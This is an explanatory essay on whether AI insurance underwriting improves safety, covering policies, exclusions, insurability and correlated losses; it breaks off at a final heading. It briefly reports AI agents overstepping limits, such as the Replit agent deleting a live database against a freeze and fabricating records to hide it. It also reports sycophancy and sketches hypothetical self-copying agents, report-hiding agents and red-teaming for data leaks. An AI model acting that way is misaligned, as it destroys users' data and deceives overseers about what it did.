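# Insurable AI Losses and Catastrophic AI Risks: Does Underwriting Improve Safety Where It Matters Most?

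## How could insurers make AI safer, and which AI risks are in question?

AI insurance covers losses that AI systems cause. A company that sells or uses an AI system (the policyholder) pays an insurer a yearly premium. In return, the insurer agrees in a contract (the policy) to pay for certain harms, which may be the company's own losses or damages it owes to people who sue it.

Before selling a policy, an insurer underwrites it by assessing the risk and deciding whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. These conditions are why people concerned with AI safety have taken an interest in insurance. An insurer that pays when an AI system fails has a motive to ask for systems that fail less often. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects insurers' reluctance to cover companies to be enough to push those companies towards clearer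 safety standards. It is much less clear that the same motive applies to the gravest AI risks, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can stop.

### One policy, from application to renewal

An airline might want insurance for a customer-service chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot once invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour the discount after losing in court. This is a routine loss, the frequent and bounded kind that insurers expect to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an insurer might handle such a risk at each stage of a policy's life. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and much of the paper describes what insurers should do rather than what most of them do now.

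The airline may already have some protection without knowing it. If its general liability policy neither names nor excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced, which is known as silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) was silent. An insurer providing silent cover has no influence on the chatbot, because it has never asked about it. Many insurers are now adding exclusions, which remove a named kind of loss from cover. An insurer that excludes a chatbot's mistakes has little reason to inspect the chatbot. The rest of this example therefore assumes that the airline has affirmative cover, which a policy expressly grants for a named AI risk.

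When the airline applies for affirmative cover, it fills in a questionnaire. The underwriter asks whether the bot recommends refunds or issues them, how closely staff watch it, who is responsible for it and how much that person understands. Good answers include records of past incidents and a procedure for reporting near misses, events that could have caused grave harm but caused little or none. The questions can also expose a bad design. Trout and colleagues cite a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three permissions: to process untrusted input, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important internal changes. A bot that reads whatever strangers type, looks up bookings and pays refunds has all three, and a stranger might get it to pay out on somebody else's ticket. The underwriter can refuse cover until the airline removes one permission,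 for instance by blocking the bot's access to booking records.

Policyholders often answer questionnaires inaccurately, sometimes deliberately, so the blueprint adds tests. In a performance evaluation, testers ask the bot ordinary refund questions and count how often it invents a rule. In red teaming, they try to make it reveal another passenger's data or issue an unauthorised payment. They do this over long conversations because a bot that firmly refuses the first prompt is often less firm by the tenth. The evaluation gives the insurer a rough probability of failure, and red teaming gives it an idea of how bad a failure could be.

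Both numbers go into the price. Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of one failure, and exposure is the amount of use. The system and sector factors adjust for how the company built the bot and which sector it works in. The accumulation loading is a surcharge for accumulation risk, the chance that one event causes claims on many of an insurer's policies at once. AI carries a lot of this risk because three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of business deployments, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

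Suppose the airline's bot holds a million conversations a year, and in one of every 10,000 it makes a false promise that costs the airline $500. The expected annual loss from these 100 false promises is $50,000. If the three adjustments together multiply this by 1.5 and the insurer wants a 10% margin, the formula gives a premium of about $83,000. A filter that halves the false promises would halve the premium, so the airline has an incentive to install it if it costs less than about $42,000 a year. Real discounts are usually smaller. Cyber insurers, for comparison, take up to 25% off for excellent security.

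The contract then sets a deductible and a policy limit. The airline pays the first part of each loss, up to the deductible, which keeps some of its own money at stake. The insurer pays the rest, but only up to the limit, however large the harm. The insurer can also require the airline to keep logs of what the bot does, repeat the tests every quarter and fix any problems they find. If the airline doesn't comply, the insurer can raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy. These ongoing checks matter more for AI than for a warehouse because both the models and the methods of attacking them change within months.

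When the bot promises a refund that does not exist, the insurer can send specialists to isolate it or roll it back to an earlier version before it repeats the promise to other customers. A claims adjuster then uses the logs to work out what happened and whether the policy covers it. The insurer can cancel the policy and refuse the claim if it relied on a materially false answer in the airline's questionnaire. For a large claim, Trout and colleagues would also make a structured report on the causes a condition of settlement. The insurer would use the findings to set the next year's price and conditions at renewal. They warn that claims data can take a year or more to affect renewal terms, by which time much of it will be out of date.

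Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways in which liability insurers regulate: risk-based pricing, underwriting, contract design, claims management, loss-prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators. The first five affect the airline directly. Research and lobbying are not tied to any single policy, and insurers have done both, for example by paying for car crash tests and pressing for airbag mandates.

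### Do insurers regulate, or only limit the damage they do?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, generalized from such observations, arguing that private insurers can set and enforce safety standards, and in some fields do it better than government agencies or courts. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs and take customers from its rivals. Once it has collected the premium, it gains from any loss that doesn't happen. Insurers also know things that policyholders don't. A homeowner knows whether she has fitted sprinklers, but probably not how much they reduce the expected cost of a fire. And an insurer can reward precautions that help people other than the buyer. The Cato Institute's condensed version of the article gives the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Because it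 also deters the theft of other people's cars, owners buy too few of them, and insurers often take 20% off the premium of those who do buy one. Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that insurers' incentives will sometimes diverge from society's.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two legal scholars who named this claim the "regulation thesis", disputed it in 2022. They objected that insurance creates moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose that cover makes the airline careless, so that its 100 false promises a year would rise to 130, and that the insurer's tests and conditions bring the number back to 110. The insurer has prevented 20 false promises, but customers still receive ten more than they would have without the policy. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, sums up the sceptics' view as "a Band-Aid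 for a problem created by insurance". Sceptics can also point to insurers that priced risks too low to win market share, and to insurers that helped policyholders escape liability through box-ticking or by hiding information.

Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm overall and sometimes doesn't, but they disagree about how often it does and under what conditions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term "net regulatory effect" for the reduction in harm that remains when insurers' prevention efforts outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. He expects this effect mainly where companies were taking too little care to begin with. He thinks the leading AI developers are in that position because they are racing for a market and because rivals capture much of the benefit of any one company's safety research. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The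 Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that liability insurers will price AI safety risks in ways that lead companies to reduce them.

### Three risks of a different kind

The airline's insurer worries about refunds, leaked data and lawsuits, but people concerned about AI catastrophe usually mean one of three other risks.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims other than those its developer or user intended. In one small case, a coding agent from the software company Replit had been told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a live database and made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss. A grave case would be an agent that manages a national electricity grid and has learned to keep its fault reports clean rather than keep the grid sound. It would hide one failing component after another until the grid collapsed in midwinter.

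Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself from its developer's computers to rented servers in several countries and continue breaking into other networks. The developer could switch off the original, but the copies would keep running, and nobody could find them all. Misalignment can lead to loss of control but doesn't always. The Replit agent did what its user had forbidden, but people could still stop it. People might also lose control when many agents react to one another faster than anyone can follow, even if none of the agents is misaligned.

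In mass-casualty misuse, the system may do exactly what its user wants. For example, a small group asks a capable model how to make a virus more contagious, grow it and release it, and the model helps. The fault lies with the user and with whatever safeguards failed to stop the request. This category is particularly hard for insurers, and Trout and colleagues expect them always to struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

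The airline could cause few of these disasters by itself. The companies that train the most capable models have much of the power to prevent them, but Trout and colleagues expect most customers for AI insurance to be businesses that build on those models or use them. The insurer's demands on the airline affect the model's developer only indirectly, if at all.

### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

Insurers and AI policy writers use "catastrophic risk" to mean very different amounts of money. To an insurer, a catastrophic loss is a rare loss of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, sued Google for $110 million over false AI-generated search results that, it says, cost it $24 million in sales in 2024. Riedenstein uses the suit as an example of a loss that Google might have passed to an insurer. Even if Google paid the full amount, the loss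 would fall a little short of the insurers' threshold. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, was far above it.

AI policy writers often use "catastrophic" to mean harm far greater than NotPetya caused. Trout and colleagues use the term "societal-scale risk" for a risk of harm so large that private insurers could not pay for it, and their rule of thumb for the threshold is $50 billion. They put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion, more than 20,000 times a $500 million loss, which an insurer would already call a catastrophe. So an insurer can truthfully advertise cover for catastrophic AI losses even if that cover would make no real difference in a pandemic.

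### What underwriting might do about the gravest risks

Three answers are possible, and the same one need not hold for every risk or every safety measure.

Underwriting may help make AI safer. Trout argues that insurers could help most with rare and enormous losses, provided they cover them knowingly. Pooling does little to protect an insurer against such a loss, so the insurer has to model the danger, monitor the policyholder and require safeguards. He does not expect this to happen without government intervention. A more modest hope is that the tests, logs and incident reports insurers develop for chatbots will later be useful for the developers of the most powerful models.

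Insurance may do nothing to prevent the largest AI disasters. An insurer whose policy limit is $50 million pays $50 million whether the disaster costs $60 million or $6 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. The developer is in a similar position once the damages exceed everything it owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages it might owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. An essay in the magazine Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where any award would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible policy. If the policy excludes the loss, the insurer has no financial reason to care about even the first $50 million. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal".

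Underwriting may instead divert effort from the graver risks. A company has a limited number of safety engineers, and an insurer that covers false refunds will reward it for assigning them to prevent false refunds. If those engineers leave a project to stop a model from helping with weapons, the company's premium falls even though the danger has grown. Some effort may also shift away from safety altogether. Trout reports that cyber insurers have sometimes responded to an incident by supplying lawyers, who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This protects the insurer's money but keeps the policyholder from learning what went wrong. Showing that diversion has occurred would require evidence that money, staff or attention had moved away from the graver risks, since a lack of progress on them would fit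 the second answer equally well.

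## Which AI losses do insurers cover, and which do they exclude?

Whether underwriting can reduce the gravest AI risks depends first on which losses insurers cover. Records of paid claims would be the best evidence, but insurers that expressly cover AI have published almost none, and several entered the market only in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have had to rely on insurers' public statements instead.

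### A map of 55 threats

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026, revised June 2026) is the most detailed attempt to answer this question. It pairs each of 55 threats, meaning ways an AI system can lead to a loss, with each of 26 insurance items, giving 1,430 combinations. Fourteen of the items are products or add-ons that expressly cover AI. Six are older kinds of policy, such as cyber insurance, that might provide silent cover. The other six are exclusions that insurers have filed or that analysts expect them to file.

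Three people independently gave each combination one of four codes, based on insurers' product pages and press releases, forms filed with regulators, and the trade press. They used language models to help find sources and check consistency, but chose the codes themselves. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still disagreed, they used the more cautious code.

| Code | Meaning | Combinations | Share of the 461 with a position |
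|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material names the threat or uses wording broad enough to catch it | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | The policy might pay, but its wording leaves the matter open | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | The wording removes the threat from cover | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | The product has nothing to do with the threat, or the evidence is too thin | 969 | – |

The 52.7% reflects what insurers say they cover, not what they pay. If a product page mentions "hallucination" (a model's invention of false facts), Leung and colleagues coded it as covered, even though the contract might define it so narrowly that few claims would succeed. For this reason, they call their count of affirmative cover an upper bound. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives examples of wording that could defeat a claim. Some AI policies cover only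 a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain, which could rule out most large language models.

The count is also not weighted by the money involved, so a small insurer's new product counts as much as a standard exclusion that hundreds of insurers could adopt.

Leung and colleagues sorted the threats into four tiers. The top tier holds losses that several insurers explicitly cover. These include hallucination, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive data, biased decisions and model drift, in which a model slowly loses accuracy as the world diverges from its training data. Nine products explicitly cover copyright infringement, and eight cover hallucination.

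The second tier consists of losses that an older policy might or might not cover, such as those from "shadow AI" (employees' use of AI tools their company hasn't approved) or from attacks that run up a company's computing bill. The third tier consists of losses that some insurers have excluded from some policies. Many of these can be insured elsewhere. For example, one insurer may sell cover for the same hallucination that another excludes.

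The last tier holds three problems that conventional insurance handles badly:

- An agent that breaks the "rule of two" can be open to data theft by design. Leung and colleagues would have the company remove a permission before it looks for insurance.
- A company that knowingly exaggerates what its AI can do has caused its own loss, and liability insurers have never wanted to pay for deliberate falsehoods.
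- A widely shared model creates accumulation risk, and no product in the study covers the combined losses.

A companion paper by four of the same researchers compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little relationship between how often a threat appeared and how much cover insurers offer for it. Seven products cover model drift, which accounted for none of the incidents. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Part of this mismatch may arise because a model that slowly gets worse is less likely to be reported. Still, insurers seem to have started with losses they could define and measure, whether or not those losses were common.

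### What the list leaves out

The 55 threats do not include loss of control or the use of AI to make a biological weapon. The nearest entries are "rogue agents", "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) and "AI offensive operations", which Leung and colleagues class as human misuse. Several insurers publicly cover rogue agents, but an agent that misbehaves inside one company's software is a much smaller problem than one whose copies nobody can find or switch off.

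The omission follows from the list's sources. Leung and colleagues took most of their threats from catalogues by OWASP and MITRE, two non-profit organisations that document weaknesses in software. These catalogues are meant to help businesses protect the AI systems they run, rather than to cover every way someone could harm the public with a powerful model.

The study's counts therefore don't show whether insurers cover or exclude the gravest risks. An ordinary general liability policy covers bodily injury to third parties. If such a policy doesn't mention AI, and a court holds the policyholder responsible for deaths that somebody caused with the policyholder's AI model, the insurer might have to pay up to the policy limit, unless another exclusion, such as one for terrorism, applied. The insurer would then have taken on part of a mass-casualty risk without asking about it or pricing it.

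The omission may also affect what underwriters look for. Leung and colleagues report that AI insurers use these same catalogues as underwriting evidence. An underwriter who worked through all 55 threats would ask about leaked passwords and poisoned training data, but nothing on the list would prompt her to ask whether the model helps people grow a virus. This gap matters a great deal when the insured company develops the underlying model, though it hardly matters for an airline's chatbot.

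Developers do discuss these risks with investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its registration statement for a stock market listing in October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that might resist shutdown, and of people using its models to develop weapons.

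### What the AI policies pay for

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, describes three ways insurers have responded to AI: letting existing policies cover the losses, attaching an endorsement (an amendment that changes what a policy covers), and selling a separate AI product.

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, is the oldest of these products and backs performance guarantees. For example, a company might sell banks a tool for screening mortgage applications and guarantee that it will classify at least 97% of them correctly. If the tool manages only 94%, the seller owes its customers the compensation it promised, and Munich Re covers the cost. Nobody has to sue or prove that the seller was careless. The insurer needs to know how accurate the tool is before it sets a price, and CSIS reports that Munich Re evaluated one such mortgage tool itself. The guarantee gives the seller a strong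 incentive to improve the guaranteed measure of performance, but no reason to work on anything else.

Armilla, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Testudo sell liability policies, which cover claims for damages against the policyholder. All three are young firms that underwrite with backing from Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace. AXA XL and Coalition instead add AI coverage to cyber insurance.

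| Insurer | What triggers payment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performs below the level its seller guaranteed | Up to $50 million |
| Armilla | A claim over a model's error or an AI agent's failure | $25 million |
| AIUC | A claim over an agent's false output, copyright infringement or data leak | $50 million |
| Testudo | A claim against a mid-sized company over harm from its AI | Not stated |
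| AXA XL | Losses from tampering with training data, or from breaches of AI regulations | Not stated |
| Coalition | A cyber loss involving AI, or the cost of responding to a deepfake | Not stated |

Leung and colleagues give the limits for Armilla and AIUC but none for the last three. The $50 million figure comes from a Munich Re spokesman in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026 republished by the Hindustan Times. CSIS says specialist AI products generally cover at most $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. Wolf River Electric's $110 million claim against Google is more than twice the highest of these limits. The $50 billion threshold that Trout and colleagues suggest for a societal-scale risk is a thousand times that limit.

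The breadth of coverage varies as much as the limits do. Leung and colleagues judged that AIUC publicly covers 44 of the 55 threats, Coalition's cyber endorsement 41, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and Munich Re 12. Munich Re's product may be the most dependable despite being the narrowest, because it pays for a measured shortfall in accuracy, which is harder to dispute than the meaning of a phrase such as "agent failure".

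Cyber endorsements can also cover less than they appear to. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it available for an AI claim. It also describes a coding agent that deleted the databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Cyber policies usually assume an intruder, but there was none in this case because the agent had a valid access token.

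Deepfakes raise a similar difficulty. Criminals used them to impersonate an Arup employee's colleagues on a video call and obtained about $25 million from the engineering firm. Some cyber insurers' fraud cover can now be triggered by a deepfaked instruction. But Leung and colleagues note that a dedicated deepfake endorsement may pay only for the response, such as investigation and legal help, and that whether the policyholder can recover the stolen money depends on the wording of a separate crime policy.

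A few products cover physical harm. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB sells small businesses a policy that covers bodily injury from machines under AI control. aicentral's *The coverage gap* gives HSB's example of an AI-managed heating and cooling system that creates a slippery floor. The same article describes an endorsement from the insurer QBE that pays fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only if the policyholder can show that it complied with the Act's governance rules. This gives policyholders a financial reason to comply, but because the standard comes from the Act, the endorsement can't be stricter about grave risks than the Act is.

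### How insurers remove AI from ordinary policies

Specialist products make up a small part of the market. Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that over 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is silent, which matches the figure Trout and colleagues gave for AI agents. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains which policies might cover such losses. General or product liability insurance is a natural fit for an accident involving a self-driving car. Employment practices insurance may cover claims over a hiring tool that discriminates. If an AI logistics system fails and halts a company's deliveries, the company's cyber or property policy may pay.

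Insurers can end this uncertainty by excluding AI losses. Most American insurers take their standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover claims by outsiders for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. According to National Law Review's *Client Alert*, form CG 40 47 excludes all three kinds of harm if they arise from generative AI. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and form CG 35 08 is for policies that cover a company's products and completed work.

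If a shop's chatbot writes faulty instructions for installing a washing machine and a customer's kitchen floods, the shop has no cover for the damage under CG 40 47. Under CG 40 48 the shop is covered for the flood, but not for a claim that the chatbot falsely called the customer a thief. An insurer that uses CG 40 48 therefore still has money at stake if AI injures people, but one that uses CG 40 47 no longer does if the AI is generative, at least under its general liability policies.

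W. R. Berkley, another large American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors, professional advisers and the managers of other people's money. It excludes claims connected with "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it. The word "alleged" may let the insurer refuse a claim merely because the person suing says AI was involved, even if it wasn't. Leung and colleagues judged that this wording excludes 39 of their 55 threats. They counted only three for Verisk's forms, but warn that the phrase "arising out of" could exclude a good deal more in practice. Bloomberg Law similarly notes that exclusions that define AI loosely might apply to losses only incidentally connected to it.

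American insurers generally need a state regulator's approval to change their standard policy wording. According to CSIS, the news outlet The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damages. CSIS also counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The number of insurers involved is far smaller, because insurers file separately in each state.

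Insurers that have permission to exclude AI losses may not do so. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. In October 2026 a company spokesman said that AIG, like many insurers, adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law says insurers have made limited use of AI exclusions so far. It says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions for data, professional services or intellectual property, any of which an insurer might invoke against an AI claim.

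Brokers may slow the adoption of AI exclusions. The head of broking at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 calling the exclusions a "backward step", and said Marsh would advise clients to leave any insurer that imposed them. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents. CSIS's description of a retreat fits what insurers have obtained the right to exclude better than what they have excluded so far.

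The move from silent cover to exclusion may harm safety less than it first appears. Insurers with silent policies weren't inspecting anyone's chatbot, so no inspections stop when they exclude AI, though a few expensive claims can no longer teach them to start. Policyholders now bear the whole loss, which removes the moral hazard and gives them more reason to be careful, provided that they notice the change and have enough money to be worth suing. Small companies may not have the money, and they may miss the change because the exclusion usually arrives in the fine print of a renewal.

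### What the frontier developers hold

The companies that train the most capable models buy the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks (relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*). OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, which would mean setting aside money from roughly $60 billion of investors' funds to pay future claims itself.

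The claims against OpenAI could exceed that cover many times over. The New York Times and a group of authors are suing the company for copyright infringement. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing it over his death, and in June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation into the company. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies could face liabilities of tens or possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell AI cover, which gives them a reason to estimate high, and nobody knows how the courts will rule. But even if the liability were only $10 billion, a $300 million policy would cover just 3% of it.

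Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over books it had allegedly used to train its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*, citing the registration statement, reports that a court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic had paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026. Music publishers, Canadian authors and news publishers, and Reddit have separate cases against it, and the filing gives no estimate of the total.

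On larger losses, National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the filing's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk before they sell shares, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects such an incident. It is better evidence that insurance is limited, because Anthropic has tried to buy it. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, says that the biggest AI companies would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

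Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's registration statement. The authors' settlement amounts to little more than 1% of that, so Anthropic is far from judgment-proof against claims of this size and has a direct financial reason to avoid another one, with or without an insurer. A $50 million policy would cover less than a two-thousandth of what the company could pay itself. Its cash also exceeds the $50 billion threshold for societal-scale risks, but it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so much less of the money may be free when a claim arrives.

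Contracts also shift some losses between developers and their customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to protect business customers against certain copyright claims, so the developers bear the cost of those claims. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). Customers often bear the cost of other kinds of harm. CSIS notes that developers cap their own liability in their contracts and leave the rest with the businesses that use their models.

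Developers still have a reason to buy policies that are small compared with their own reserves. Insurers told the Wall Street Journal that such a policy reassures regulators and investors by showing that an outsider has assessed the risk and is willing to bear part of it. Underwriters often price AI policies by running simulations to see how frequently a model makes mistakes, which the newspaper described as a de facto audit. A developer might change its system to pass, even if the policy covers little. But a low error rate in a simulation is weak evidence of what the model would do for a user who wanted a weapon, unless the underwriter also tested for that.

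Directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives from personal liability, could put pressure on the people who run AI companies. Sellers reports that it is becoming more expensive for Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that this insurance could strengthen a voluntary industry agreement on internal safety controls. If staff reported a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny the executives cover. The threat of uninsured personal losses would give executives a strong reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to keep staff from putting them in writing.

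## Why do catastrophic AI risks fall outside private insurance?

Specialist AI policies pay at most $50 million, and even the richest developers cannot buy cover in the billions. This is partly because insurers are cautious in a new market. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, also offered narrow cover and very low limits, according to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, an international insurers' group. Cyber cover grew as insurers learned what hacking cost, and some AI cover will probably grow similarly. But experience won't remove the obstacles that come from the size and pattern of the losses.

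### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers can judge a new risk against a list of criteria that the insurance theorist Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Jia and colleagues divide the list into nine criteria, while Leung and colleagues count eight and condense them into six. The table applies the nine criteria to a chatbot's false statement, a defect in a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other companies build products), and a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help. The verdicts are rough, and an underwriter could dispute several of them.

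| Criterion | What the insurer needs | False chatbot statement | Defect in a foundation model used by thousands of firms | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by accident | Met | Met, but one accident causes many losses | Not met: an attacker chooses the time and method |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst case is within the insurer's means | Met | Doubtful: every firm may claim at once | Not met: losses could reach trillions of dollars |
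| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate and possible to estimate | Met | Moderate for each firm, very large in total | Not met |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to learn from | Met | Doubtful: serious defects are rare | Not met: there is no known case |
| Information | The insurer can check how risky the buyer is | Mostly met, through testing | Doubtful: the insurer inspects the firm, not the model's developer | Not met: nobody knows who the attacker will be |
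| Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and the buyer can afford it | Met | Doubtful: the insurer must hold large reserves | Not met for full cover |
| Coverage limits | The buyer finds the policy limit worth having | Met | Doubtful: insurers keep limits low | Not met: any limit is a tiny part of the harm |
| Public policy | The cover does not reward wrongdoing | Met | Met | Met if the money goes to victims |
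| Law | The law allows the cover and makes clear who must pay | Mostly met | Unclear whether the firm or the developer is liable | Unclear whether a developer is liable for a criminal's act |

The chatbot's error meets almost every test of insurability, while the pandemic meets few of them. The shared defect is harder to classify because it looks like the chatbot's error when an underwriter considers one policy, but like a catastrophe when she adds up all the policies she has sold.

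When Jia and colleagues applied the criteria to businesses' use of generative AI, they found that the hardest to meet were those on maximum possible loss, average loss, and information asymmetry, the gap between what a buyer knows about its own risk and what an insurer can find out. Faulty AI-written code, for example, could shut down services that many companies depend on. The information gap matters because the riskiest companies may be the most eager to buy insurance. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries, demand for AI cover was higher among businesses that had already suffered severe AI failures.

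Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective. They leave risks to society at large for others to study, so the three problems they describe already arise from ordinary business use, without an event such as a pandemic. An insurer can narrow the information gap with tests and audits, but it can do much less about the maximum loss, except cap its own share.

### Why selling more policies may not help

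Leung and colleagues treat the independence of losses as a separate criterion because pooling depends on it. An insurer with many policies can predict its total claims fairly well if one policyholder's losses are unrelated to another's.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance every year of a $1 million loss. It should expect ten claims a year, or $10 million. How far a real year strays from ten depends on the variance of the number of losses:

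variance = n·p·(1−p)·[1+(n−1)ρ]

Here n is the number of policies, p is the yearly chance of a loss on each, and ρ is the correlation between losses on any two policies. ρ is 0 if losses are independent and 1 if losses on all the policies always occur together. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far results typically fall from the average.

With independent losses, the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 9.9, so the standard deviation is about 3.1 claims, or $3.1 million. An insurer holding $20 million would almost never run short. If ρ is 0.1, the bracketed term rises from 1 to 100.9 and the standard deviation rises to about $31.6 million, while expected claims stay at $10 million.

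Even a correlation as low as 0.1 can allow a disastrous year. It would arise, for instance, if in 99 years out of 100 the insurer received about seven claims, and in the remaining year a shared defect gave every policyholder a 32% chance of a loss, producing about 320 claims. The long-run average would still be ten claims a year. An insurer could go decades without such a year, and its prices would look more than adequate throughout.

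An insurer couldn't solve this problem by selling more policies. If losses are independent, going from 1,000 policies to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of total claims from 31% of expected claims to 10%. If the correlation between losses (ρ) is 0.1, the standard deviation stays above 300% of expected claims with either number of policies.

The insurer in this example would need roughly $300 million in reserve to survive the bad year. If its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, that would cost the insurer $15 million a year, more than the expected claims. The break-even premium would rise from $10,000 a policy to $25,000, even though no policyholder had become more likely to suffer a loss. Very large single losses cause similar trouble even when they are independent. Trout and colleagues point out that if one loss can dwarf all the others, each new policy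 may add more risk than its premium covers.

### How AI losses could arrive together

Any of the three companies behind most business deployments can change its model for all its users at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later because many people found the model sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing users' delusions. A similar change in a model that gives financial or medical advice could cause losses at thousands of companies in the same week.

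A new model can also raise everyone's risk without having a defect. Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first restricted access so that others could fix the flaws, because a criminal with the same ability could have attacked even companies that use no AI. A single appeal ruling that widened developers' liability would also increase expected claims on all the policies insurers had already sold. Trout and colleagues say that unforeseen changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

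Some features of the industry reduce the correlation. Most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another provider, and developers usually fix new flaws quickly. Researchers have shown that a malicious instruction can spread from one AI agent to another, but so far only in demonstrations. Nobody knows what value of ρ an insurer should use, partly because nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models, cloud computers and data sources.

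Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only really new insurability problem in their study. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb one very large AI loss but could not readily price an upstream provider's mistake that hit many policyholders at once. For now, insurers protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding large failures at the model providers. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions until insurers can model the danger better. The exclusions make sense for an insurer that wants to stay solvent, but they also weaken its reason to care how well the developer built the model.

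### How much insurers could pay, and at what price

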